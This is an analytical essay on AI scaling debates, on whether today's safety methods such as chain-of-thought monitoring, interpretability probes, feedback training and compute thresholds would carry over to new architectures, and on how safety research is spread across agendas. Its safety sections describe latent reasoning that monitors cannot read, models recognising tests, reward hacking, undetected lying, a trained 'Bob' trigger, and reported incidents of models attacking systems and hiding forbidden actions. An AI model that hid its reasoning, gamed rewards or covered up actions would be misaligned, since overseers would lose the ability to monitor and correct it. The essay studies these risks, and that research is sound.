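Sutton also wrote the best-known defence of relying on compute. *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from 2019, describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying to them, but progress then levels off. Eventually a simpler method that can use much more computation overtakes their program. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those built on human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go, computer vision and speech recognition. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods that keep improving with more compute, and named two, search and learning.

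People often quote the essay in support of bigger language models, but it doesn't mention them, and Sutton doesn't think they clearly follow its advice. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they use vast amounts of compute but also absorb vast amounts of human knowledge from text. He said language models will be another example of the bitter lesson if systems that learn from their own experience overtake them.

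Developers have since moved some way towards Sutton's position. Sutskever said he had heard that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for the initial training. But a typical model's weights stop changing once it is released, so it doesn't keep learning from experience as Sutton wants.

Another argument for concentrating on one approach is that a shared method makes work easier to reuse. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept this, and compare the transformer to the shared tools that let scientists from different disciplines work together without agreeing on everything. They are more sceptical of the idea that a single method benefits science in the same way as a single theory. A unified theory in physics is valuable because it explains why different things happen. Researchers can't yet explain why transformers work so well on either language or images, so using them for both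 explains little.

They worry mainly about the sciences that use machine learning. If a biologist finds the same pattern with two very different methods, it is less likely to be an artifact of either one. If both methods are transformers, they may share the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The second method can be less accurate than the first, as long as it is good enough to give a meaningful answer. This is a better argument for variety than the claim that some neglected method would have outperformed deep learning.

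Fishman and Hancox-Li also describe a case in which increased compute hid a lack of progress. In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together, researchers published steadily better results for over a decade. Most of the improvement disappeared once researchers accounted for the newer methods' larger compute budgets.

### Predictions of a wall

Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, many readers thought it absurd to train such a large model for moderately better scores. But Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 had not run into the diminishing returns many people expected and that further scaling would bring new abilities. Eight months before ChatGPT came out and a year before GPT-4, Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Models have since come close to the top score on the hardest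 BIG-bench tasks without using the quarter of America's electricity projected in an estimate he cited. That estimate might still have been right about scaling the methods of 2022, because methods have also improved.

Doubts about scaling returned in late 2024, when the Obsolete Newsletter collected reports that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and that other laboratories were having similar trouble. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* argued that it was premature to declare the end of model scaling, and that the industry's sudden changes of opinion showed its leaders' forecasts were unreliable. The reports seem to have been right that larger initial training runs were bringing smaller gains, but they were a poor guide to AI progress overall, because developers found that they could also scale reinforcement learning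 and the time a model spends on an answer.

Chollet's puzzles have had a similar history. Models got through the first version faster than he had expected, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, made harder ones. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small games without telling it the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent in 2026 and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. MindStudio objects that OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. ARC Prize called the result a real step forward in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. Still, the games test whether a model can learn new rules efficiently, which Chollet had said language models could not do.

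In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. This conjecture from 1859, about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If mistakes accumulated as in LeCun's formula, an average of one error per million lines would leave only about a one in 24 million chance that the whole proof was correct. Work on this scale is possible because the checker rejects bad steps and the model can try again. LeCun's argument may still apply where the model gets no feedback on its mistakes.

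Marcus was closer to right about reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter score, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Problems with vision accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Reliability is still a weakness, but a much smaller one than Marcus described in 2022.

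It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to scaling. Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which suggests a change of architecture in which the model runs some of its layers more than once. Sutskever told Patel that the difference between scaling and using compute better was becoming ambiguous. Defenders of scaling can count reinforcement learning as one more thing to scale, while critics can count it as the new idea that scaling needed. On either reading, the critics who expected AI to stall were wrong, but those who said that more of the same would not be enough can reasonably claim to have been right.

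Scaling could also slow for practical reasons. Epoch AI expects that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute will add about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it, because the company must build data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. It estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The delay would slow progress even if the scaling laws held, and would leave less compute for trying out new ideas.

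### Tasks that no program can check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Some of the clearest results from 2026 fit this description:

| Task | Who or what graded it | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest FrontierMath problems | Program | 98% |
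| ARC-AGI-3 | Program | 99.9% |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean | Proved |
| Epoch AI's own work | Staff, by hand | 82% on average, no task up to the standard for employees |
| Designing tests of AI for METR | METR researchers | None useful |
| Answering the question of an unpublished AI paper | The paper's authors | Both attempts rejected |

The last of these comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which was designed to avoid both narrow tests and unreliable peer review. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the question. The study covered only two papers, and the graders already had answers in mind, which may have made them hard to please.

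METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, used a wider set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and that METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations the models designed.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score. Checking whether a model's code runs takes seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take years. An essay in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, had predicted that models would improve greatly by training on their own attempts only in exceptional areas, possibly including code. Mathematics and programming turned out to be two such areas, and both are very large.

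The gap may not keep growing. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Three weeks later, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported 65 per cent again for the new Astra but a score 17 points higher for the new Fable. If the two rounds of grading are comparable, Fable improved greatly on open-ended work between versions.

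These tasks are where a better approach would have the most room to improve on language models. But nobody has tested a world model or a program synthesiser on METR's or Epoch AI's tasks, and most such systems couldn't attempt them. The weakness of language models on open-ended work is a reason to fund alternatives, though it isn't evidence that they would do any better.

### Money, jobs and closed research lines

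Scaling has crowded out an approach if that approach has less support than it would have had without the boom. A falling share of papers or money is not enough to show this, because the total has grown so much.

The most direct evidence comes from inside companies. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, saying that other work was progressing faster, though it has since returned to robotics. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, the long-term research laboratory that LeCun founded, but spared the new group building its most advanced models. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. Managers at both companies had to choose between lines of research, and scaling was usually the safer choice.

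The pressure is less direct in universities. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) argues that reviewers who ask for large experiments push costs beyond what most university laboratories can afford, which makes those laboratories depend on companies. In a personal account, *AI research is dead, long live AI* (2026), the language researcher Roth describes a field that language models have "completely hollowed out", with older subjects such as the analysis of grammar left to linguists. Roth estimates that at least half of AI papers now do little more than arrange prompts to an existing model. That figure is only one person's impression, though it fits the steep rise in papers on language models at the main conferences.

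Researchers also neglect some approaches for reasons other than cost. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that biological neurons transform their inputs before adding them up, while artificial ones transform only the total. Researchers could often copy the biological version by changing one line of code, but few have, because most aren't trying to imitate the brain.

The best evidence against crowding out is the money that critics of scaling have raised. Sutskever's company has raised about $3 billion. LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026, as did Ineffable Intelligence, which Sutton's collaborator David Silver founded to build systems that learn from experience. Before the boom, no one would have expected a company without a product to raise so much. Investors are probably willing to put in these sums because language models made large profits from AI look possible,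 so scaling may have brought these alternatives more funding than they would otherwise have had.

The three companies' $5 billion is about 1 per cent of the $500 billion that, according to Dubach, the largest cloud companies were committing to AI infrastructure. That comparison understates how well funded the alternatives are, because much of the infrastructure serves customers. In Kellogg's account, Sutskever argues that his company can spend on research what its rivals spend on running their products, and that a really different idea shouldn't need the largest scale to be proven. That is true if a few researchers can make an approach work, but not if it needs many researchers before it shows results.

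The money has also gone to a narrow group. Sutskever, LeCun and Silver all became famous through deep learning, and their three companies are building on it. Investors seem willing to back a new goal or a new kind of training data when it comes from someone with a record of success. There is much less sign of billion-dollar investments in symbolic methods, or in people who spent the past decade outside deep learning. If scaling has crowded out any research, it is more likely to be work of this kind than LeCun's.

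### Will AI researchers widen the search?

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and they could try ideas that people neglect or repeat popular ones faster. So far, the ideas they propose are less varied than those of human researchers.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI agents sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas, collecting 219,655 across 12 fields of science. Within each research area, the average distance in meaning was 0.554 between AI ideas and 0.599 between human papers, making the AI figure 7.5 per cent lower. Combining models barely helped, since ideas from two different models were only 0.570 apart. The AI ideas also covered 28.5 per cent of the following year's most common keywords, compared with 36.5 per cent for human papers that built on the same work. The AI ideas were more alike than the human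 papers in every field except mathematics.

The study's design may explain some of the gap. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie near their average, and averages vary less than individual papers. Four of the five models were also small. But the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the least varied ideas, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily produce more varied ideas.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked nine models for a new idea based on that work. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas involved connecting separate lines of research, compared with 12 per cent of the human ones. The people more often tried to explain or measure something, or to find out where a method fails. Here too the task may have encouraged the result, because the instructions told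 the models to look for gaps across several papers. Anyone given several papers and asked to propose one project will naturally think of combining them.

A narrower range of ideas does harm only if some of the missing ideas are good. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) tested this by examining human responses in these blind spots, where AI responses are rare. The human responses did not appear to be low in quality. The blind spots persisted across 66 models, and having people work with AI did not remove them.

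Agents that run experiments have similar habits. On Epoch AI's research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) examines how automated research loops can get stuck on variations of one solution, and cites earlier evidence that AI-generated research ideas often repeat published work without credit. Developers are trying to correct this. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), agents are instructed to consider whether they are merely following the others, which assumptions they all share, and how they could depart from them. But prompts alone may not be enough, since Tang and Yang's agents were also told to be original, in one case to propose something "unlike anything seen before".

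AI could widen the search more by doing the engineering for ideas that people choose. A lack of software is one of the main obstacles to unusual approaches. The agents that failed to answer their research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* still completed all the programming.

Everyone working on language models can get the same help from AI, and the largest companies can afford the most of it. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may already be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If leading laboratories use AI mainly to improve the models they already have, other approaches could fall further behind even while progressing faster than ever.

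## Would today's safety methods work on a different kind of AI?

Some of today's safety methods would work on a different kind of AI. Most of the interpretability tools that researchers have tried on recurrent networks work with modest changes, and behavioural tests need only a system whose behaviour can be observed. Reading a model's reasoning fails once that reasoning is no longer expressed in words, and training on human feedback would be much less effective on a system that hadn't learned from human text. Nobody has built an advanced AI in a radically different way, so nobody has tried these methods on one.

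"A different kind of AI" can mean three things. The architecture can change while training stays the same, as when a recurrent network replaces a transformer but still learns to predict the next word. The training method can change, for instance if a system learns only from rewards or video, or keeps learning after release. Or the system might not learn at all, like the rule-based programs of the 1980s. Each of these changes threatens different safety methods:

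| Method | New architecture | Training without human text | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Fails if the steps bypass words | Fails unless the system learns language some other way | The program can log its steps |
| Interpretability | Most tools tried so far carry over | Tools may run but find unfamiliar concepts | People read the rules instead |
| Human feedback | Works | Much weaker | Nothing to train |
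| Behavioural tests | Work | Work best if learning stops at release | Work |
| Compute thresholds | Fail if the design needs far less compute | Fail if the method needs far less compute | Fail |

The experiments described below concern only the "New architecture" column, and nearly all of them used small models. The other entries are inferences from how each method works.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

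A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, before it answers a hard question. A second program, the monitor, can read these steps and flag signs of harmful intent, so the developer can block the action or have a person check it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, cite models that wrote "Let's sabotage", or explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website.

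The method relies on how a transformer passes information along. While the model processes one token, information moves only from the first layer to the last. It can return to the first layer only as a written token. If a model with 100 layers answers immediately, a chain of steps that each depend on the one before can be at most 100 layers long. If the model writes 1,000 tokens first, the chain can be about 100,000 layers long. So a transformer has to write something down when a task needs a long enough chain, and people can usually understand what it writes because it learned to write from human text.

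Korbak and colleagues call the method imperfect. A model could leave the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the text, and some harmful acts need little reasoning. On easier tasks, models often don't need to write down their reasoning but tend to do so anyway, and further training could remove that tendency.

Replacing attention with the newer recurrent layers would probably do little damage. Each of these layers passes its summary to the same layer at the next token, so information can still get from the last layer back to the first only through words. These updates add few steps that must happen in order, because a chip can merge them. But recurrent layers are good at following a long series of changes, so a hybrid might internally keep track of some things that a transformer would write down.

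Latent reasoning models don't write out their reasoning steps in words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how two of them, Coconut and CODI, work. The model feeds the last layer's list of numbers back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. It repeats this a set number of times and then answers in words. A word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, while a list of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can hold about 12,000 bits. Hidden steps could therefore contain far more information than written ones, and a monitor would have no text to read.

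In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested how opaque latent reasoning models are. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and of a Llama model with about a billion parameters on one set of arithmetic problems and two of logic problems. On the logic problems, the models nearly always gave the same answer even when the researchers removed all six hidden steps. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47 and 98 per cent of their reasoning to give the same answer.

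On arithmetic the hidden steps did matter, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read them. They compared each list of numbers with the model's vocabulary and kept the ten closest matches. For a problem about how long it took to do three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus, the matches included the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70. Depending on the model, they found a complete correct solution in 65 to 93 per cent of the problems that the model got right. However, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's hidden steps had little effect on its answers, and concludes that the steps are mostly placeholders. This fits the results on logic better than those on arithmetic.

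This is reassuring about current latent models, but less so about future ones. Coconut and CODI both learn from worked solutions, so we would expect their hidden steps to resemble those solutions. A model that developed hidden reasoning by trial and error would be less likely to reason as people do. The decoding also worked less well when the model's answer was wrong, and a monitor is most needed when a model does something unexpected. If latent models improve, developers will have a commercial reason to adopt them. The Llama version of CODI solved 56 per cent of the arithmetic problems, compared with 59 per cent for written reasoning, and generated fewer than half as many tokens.

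Written reasoning can also become less useful even if the architecture stays the same. Korbak and colleagues list four threats to it, three of which concern training. With enough reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning may drift away from readable English. Developers may reward reasoning for looking good, which teaches the model to hide whatever looks bad. Rewarding only the final answer for looking good can have a similar effect, since the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer.

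Some of this may already be happening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible cause is that Astra runs some of its layers more than once, as Latent Space reported, which would let it take more steps between one token and the next.

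Developers can try to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for informative reasoning had this effect, even when its reasoning had already become less useful. It is unclear whether the gains would last through further training or hold up if a model tried to evade the monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers can rely on this kind of monitoring only if the most advanced AIs "keep looking like LLMs". Otherwise, developers may need to train another model to translate hidden reasoning into text.

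### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a network. Most of their tools use activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next for every token. Recurrent language models also have activations, so the tools at least have data to analyze.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such tools on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. One was steering, in which researchers average a model's activations over examples of a behaviour, subtract the average over examples of the opposite, and add the difference back in while the model runs. They tested seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and resistance to being shut down. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 20 points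 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It had almost no effect on flattery in either model. The researchers could also steer the recurrent models through the running summary, which has no counterpart in a transformer, but steering through both the activations and the summary added little.

The tuned lens turns the activations of a middle layer into a prediction of the next word. It worked on the recurrent models much as it does on transformers, with predictions that improve at each layer.

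In the test most relevant to safety, Paulo and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that reads activations, to recognise correct answers to easy questions that mentioned "Alice". On hard questions that mentioned Bob, the probe could still pick out correct answers even though the model gave wrong ones. It scored above 70 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50, and it worked about as well on Mamba as on the transformer. A probe like this might one day reveal information that a system has but leaves out of its answers.

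In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for the same concepts in Mamba and in Pythia, a transformer of similar size. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a punctuation mark or a topic. For every Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity had the highest correlation with it over a million tokens. A correlation of 1 means that two features rise and fall together perfectly.

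| Where they looked for the best match | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than retraining the same one. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidates for each match. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or symbol. Complex features matched less well, and the ones that matter for safety, such as an intention to deceive, are likely to be complex. The result is evidence that concepts survive a change of architecture, but both models learned from the same text, so it doesn't show whether concepts would also survive a change of training data.

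Tools that depend on attention carry over less well. A transformer's attention weights record how strongly each token draws on every earlier one, so a researcher can see where a piece of information came from. A recurrent layer's summary contains no such record, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the tools available for these summaries can only roughly trace an output back to its sources. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) found no systematic difference between the features of a small Mamba and a small Pythia. But Mamba grouped unrelated formatting oddities together in "junk drawer" neurons, while Pythia had separate features for them. Nagaraj attributes this grouping to the limited space in Mamba's summary.

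The history of the field is mildly encouraging. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers first traced circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a task, in convolutional networks. The formulas they later developed for transformers don't apply directly to convolutional networks, but the general approach still worked when they moved from images to text. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit for repeating an earlier sequence has much the same structure in Mamba as in transformers, except that Mamba stores information about each token one position late.

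Interpretability research has had to change even though the leading models are still language models. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain completely how a network works, but in December 2026 Lindsey announced that it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models write down less of their thinking, so monitors need to read activations as well as text. Another was that the team needed to investigate cases in which Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

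This shift could make the methods easier to apply to other kinds of AI, because a latent reasoning model still has activations for a monitor to read. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, uses a single linear formula per layer to identify the concepts a model is working with, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a more reliable version in *Circuits Updates*. Lindsey cautions that such monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

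### Training on human feedback

To make a language model helpful and honest, developers start with a network trained to predict human text. People, or another model following written principles, pick the better of two answers from it. Developers train a separate network to predict these preferences, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the separate network scores highly. A penalty usually keeps the adjusted model close to the original.

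A modest amount of feedback is enough because the model can already produce the desired behaviour. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, illustrates this with invented figures in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Suppose that a model has to produce a difficult mathematical proof. Its chance of success might be:

- 10^(−50) before training
- 0.1 per cent after learning to predict text
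- 1 per cent after training on feedback
- 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

The chance improves by about 49.5 factors of ten in total, and prediction accounts for 47 of them, or 95 per cent. On this view, feedback mostly selects among behaviours the model has already learned from people, so a rater who marks an answer as dishonest doesn't have to teach the model what honesty is.

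A new architecture need not change this. Paulo and colleagues turned Mamba and RWKV into chat models with the same kind of written examples that developers use for transformers. A system that had learned only from video or by trial and error would be much harder to train this way. People could still train it by rewarding behavior they liked, as Paul Christiano and others did in 2017 when they used human preferences to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with no language involved. Raters can see whether a backflip succeeded, but they may miss a lie. If they punish only the lies they notice, a system earns the same reward for lying undetected as for being honest. A system without human concepts would have no particular reason to learn to be honest rather than to hide its lies. It would also have to learn to read before it could follow written principles.

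Language models may also be moving in this direction as reinforcement learning takes up more of their training. Byrnes notes that most of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the weights. But he says people should worry more about scheming in language models too if reinforcement learning came to supply much more of their competence.

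### Tests of behaviour

Testers also put a system in a situation and record what it does, such as whether it helps with a cyberattack or cheats when given the chance. These tests don't depend on a particular architecture or require access to the system's internals, so they would also work on a robot or a hand-written program. Testers would need new tasks, though, for a system that can't read.

Behavioural test results apply to later use only if the system stays the same. Most current models roughly meet this condition, since their weights stop changing at release. Even so, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Korbak and colleagues note that developers can sometimes detect this by reading the model's reasoning, so losing written reasoning would weaken behavioural tests as well.

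Byrnes expects future systems to keep learning while they work, so that even a well-intentioned one "becomes a different AI as you run it". If a company released 1,000 copies and each learned from its own customer, there would soon be 1,000 different systems to test. Testers could repeat their tests at intervals, but a system might change a lot between tests.

Byrnes also doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise a stronger one by checking a sample of its decisions. An AI that has spent six months building a company bases each decision on what it has learned, so a supervisor would have to repeat much of the work to judge a single decision. This objection seems too pessimistic about some kinds of harm, because a supervisor needs little background to see that a system has copied itself to an outside server or deleted its own logs. The objection is much stronger for harm that looks like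 an ordinary business decision.

### Rules triggered by training compute

Some regulations use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one of 10^26. These rules rely on the assumption that dangerous abilities require a lot of training compute. They are practical because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

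In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that compute is a poor proxy for risk even among today's models, since small ones can outperform much larger ones. Thresholds on training compute also leave out the compute a model uses to answer, which can greatly extend what it can do. None of the policies had justified its choice of number. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with measures of performance in an index of risk.

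A more efficient design would make the problem worse. By Gundlach and colleagues' rough extrapolation, an old recurrent network would have needed about 350 times as much compute as a transformer at the budgets of 2023. If a new design had the same advantage over the transformer, it could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using:

10^26 / 350 ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

That is less than half of what Llama 3 8B used, and far below both thresholds.

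Byrnes expects a much larger jump in efficiency. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a brain-like system could reach human level after training on a single gaming GPU. At 100 trillion operations a second, such a chip would take more than 3,000 years to reach the EU's threshold. Tens of thousands of groups could then train a dangerous system, and monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. Byrnes bases this guess on his views about how the brain computes, which many people would dispute, but the rules would fail even if the gain in efficiency were much smaller.

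Hooker's moving threshold wouldn't solve this problem if it still ranked models by compute, because the new system would rank near the bottom. The performance measures in the proposed index could identify the system, but only after somebody had built and tested it.

### Systems that don't learn

A program made of hand-written rules can't be trained on feedback, and it uses no training compute. But people can inspect it directly, and it can record which rule led to each decision. Program synthesis is an intermediate case because its output is still code.

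A person could read every line of a large program and still not foresee what it will do in an unusual case. For some requirements, a computer can check every case instead. It might show that a program never sends files outside a company, because engineers can state that requirement exactly. But nobody can yet define honesty precisely enough for a computer to check it, so behavioural tests would still be necessary.

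A system that doesn't learn can also pursue a badly stated goal. A planner told to minimise the number of complaints in a database could delete the database. A synthesiser searching for a program that passes ten tests could return one that only lists the ten expected answers.

### The case that little would carry over

Byrnes makes the most detailed argument that findings about language models are a poor guide to the AI that comes next. He agrees that current models mostly seem nice, and doubts that this is a front. But he thinks the niceness comes from learning to predict human text, which trains a model to write what it has seen people write. People who behave kindly in text usually aren't plotting to betray anyone, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either.

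The brain-like system that Byrnes expects would learn a model of the world, make plans and improve them through reinforcement learning, rather than imitate in this way. That makes it closer to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, than to ChatGPT. Such a system might see a man queuing for ice cream and learn that queues lead to ice cream. That knowledge would not make the system want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream, or make it care about the man. It could learn everything about human values as facts and use those facts to manipulate people.

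Its goals would come from its reward function, the code that scores its behaviour. Reinforcement-learning systems are known for earning reward in ways nobody intended. One program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In language models, the penalty for straying from human-like text limits this behaviour. Byrnes argues that a brain-like system couldn't have such a penalty, because reinforcement learning would have to build all its competence from scratch.

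Nobody has built the system Byrnes describes, so his argument rests on theory and on analogies with people. The analogies offer some hope, because he thinks human brains are systems of this kind, and most people care about others. He infers that the genome contains the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code that produce compassion and a wish to follow norms, and he is trying to work out what that code is. He therefore thinks safety research for such a system is possible now, but that it has little in common with most current work on language models.

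*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion. It points out that worries about very capable AI began with observations of people, who can plan, deceive and steer the world towards their goals. Later systems may be able to do these things even if a language model can't. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the title's claim is too strong for systems trained by the same method as today's models.

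### The case that the main problems stay the same

Paul Christiano made an influential argument for the opposite approach in 2016, a year before the transformer appeared. He urged safety researchers to concentrate on AI built from known techniques, without new insights into the nature of intelligence. He expected developers to train such a system with reinforcement learning, and saw no way to make the system serve human wishes instead of some easily calculated score. His example was a company run by software that maximises profit. While such companies were weak, laws could control them. If they became much more capable than their owners and the police, nobody would have a ready way to make them serve anyone's interests.

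This argument applies whether the system is a transformer, a recurrent network or something else that learns from rewards, because training finds behaviour that scores well and the score never captures everything people want. The system need not be trying to get a high score, as Christiano has acknowledged. The program in Byrnes's Tetris example was nothing like a language model, but it had the same fault as models that rewrite a test so that their code passes.

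Christiano also argued that uncertainty about the final design reduces the value of safety research less than it seems to. If there are four equally likely designs and each needs a completely different safety method, researchers who pick one have a one in four chance that their work will apply. Knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most four times as useful. In general, it would make the work more useful by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. In practice the gain should be smaller, because methods for one design will probably help with others.

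The formula is less comforting if the right design isn't among the known candidates. If the most likely candidate has only a 5 per cent chance of being right, knowing the answer could make the work up to 20 times as useful. Christiano thought that large decisions about architecture were the details most likely to matter, and that there were few plausible options. The experiments with Mamba suggest that architecture matters less than he feared, as long as training stays the same. They don't address Byrnes's objection, which is about training.

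Christiano and Byrnes both expect trouble from reinforcement learning with a poorly chosen reward. They differ more over the value of working with the systems available now. The incidents that Lindsey's team investigates could support either of them. They may show that current models already have the problems Christiano described, which would make those models useful for research, or that heavier reinforcement learning is reducing the niceness that models got from human text, as Byrnes predicted.

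The history of feedback training gives Christiano some support. A method he helped develop on simulated robots and video games became a standard way to make language models helpful. According to a reader's summary, Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes a broader version of this point, that improvements in capability have usually combined well with existing safety methods. But feedback training was more powerful on language models because they had already learned from human text, an advantage that Byrnes's kind of system would lack.

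## Should safety research spread its bets?

Safety researchers should probably spread their effort somewhat more widely, while keeping most of it on today's models. By one count, about 4 per cent of full-time technical safety researchers work on agendas that don't start from current language models. That share is about right if the AI that matters will very likely resemble today's, but much too small if there is only an even chance that it will. The safest bet is work that would help whether or not it does.

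### Counting safety research

There is no good count of what share of safety research concerns language models, and no count of funders' grants by kind of AI. The available counts sort papers, people or projects by topic, which gives only a rough idea of that share.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Three topics account for 72 per cent of them: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (adjusting a model so that it behaves as its developers want). Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems in general, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers to 0.6 per cent. Silva links the change in topics to the field's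 move towards language models.

But the number of agent foundations papers did not fall. Their share went from 17.6 per cent of 34 papers, which is six, to 0.6 per cent of 1,282, which is about eight. Silva's definitions also favour language models, because they count attacks on language models as safety research but exclude attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research.

Conference papers are also only part of the literature. Silva found two papers from a six-year period on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by Arb Research, also covers preprints and blog posts, and lists 22 pieces of work on control for one year.

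Counting people avoids some of these problems. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 604 full-time technical safety staff by organisation. Of these, 319 (53 per cent) are at organisations that mainly study language-model safety, interpretability, evaluations, control or how to monitor written reasoning, and most of that work uses language models. Another 180 are at organisations with mixed agendas, such as Google DeepMind. Only about 24 (4 per cent) are at organisations devoted to agent foundations, other theory, provable safety, brain-like AI or Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI.

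McAleese estimated these numbers from staff pages and published work, and commenters thought he had undercounted staff at the large laboratories. *Shallow review* puts the number of people who train models to behave well at more than 500 "in some sense". If most of them are missing from McAleese's list, the 4 per cent falls to about 2 per cent.

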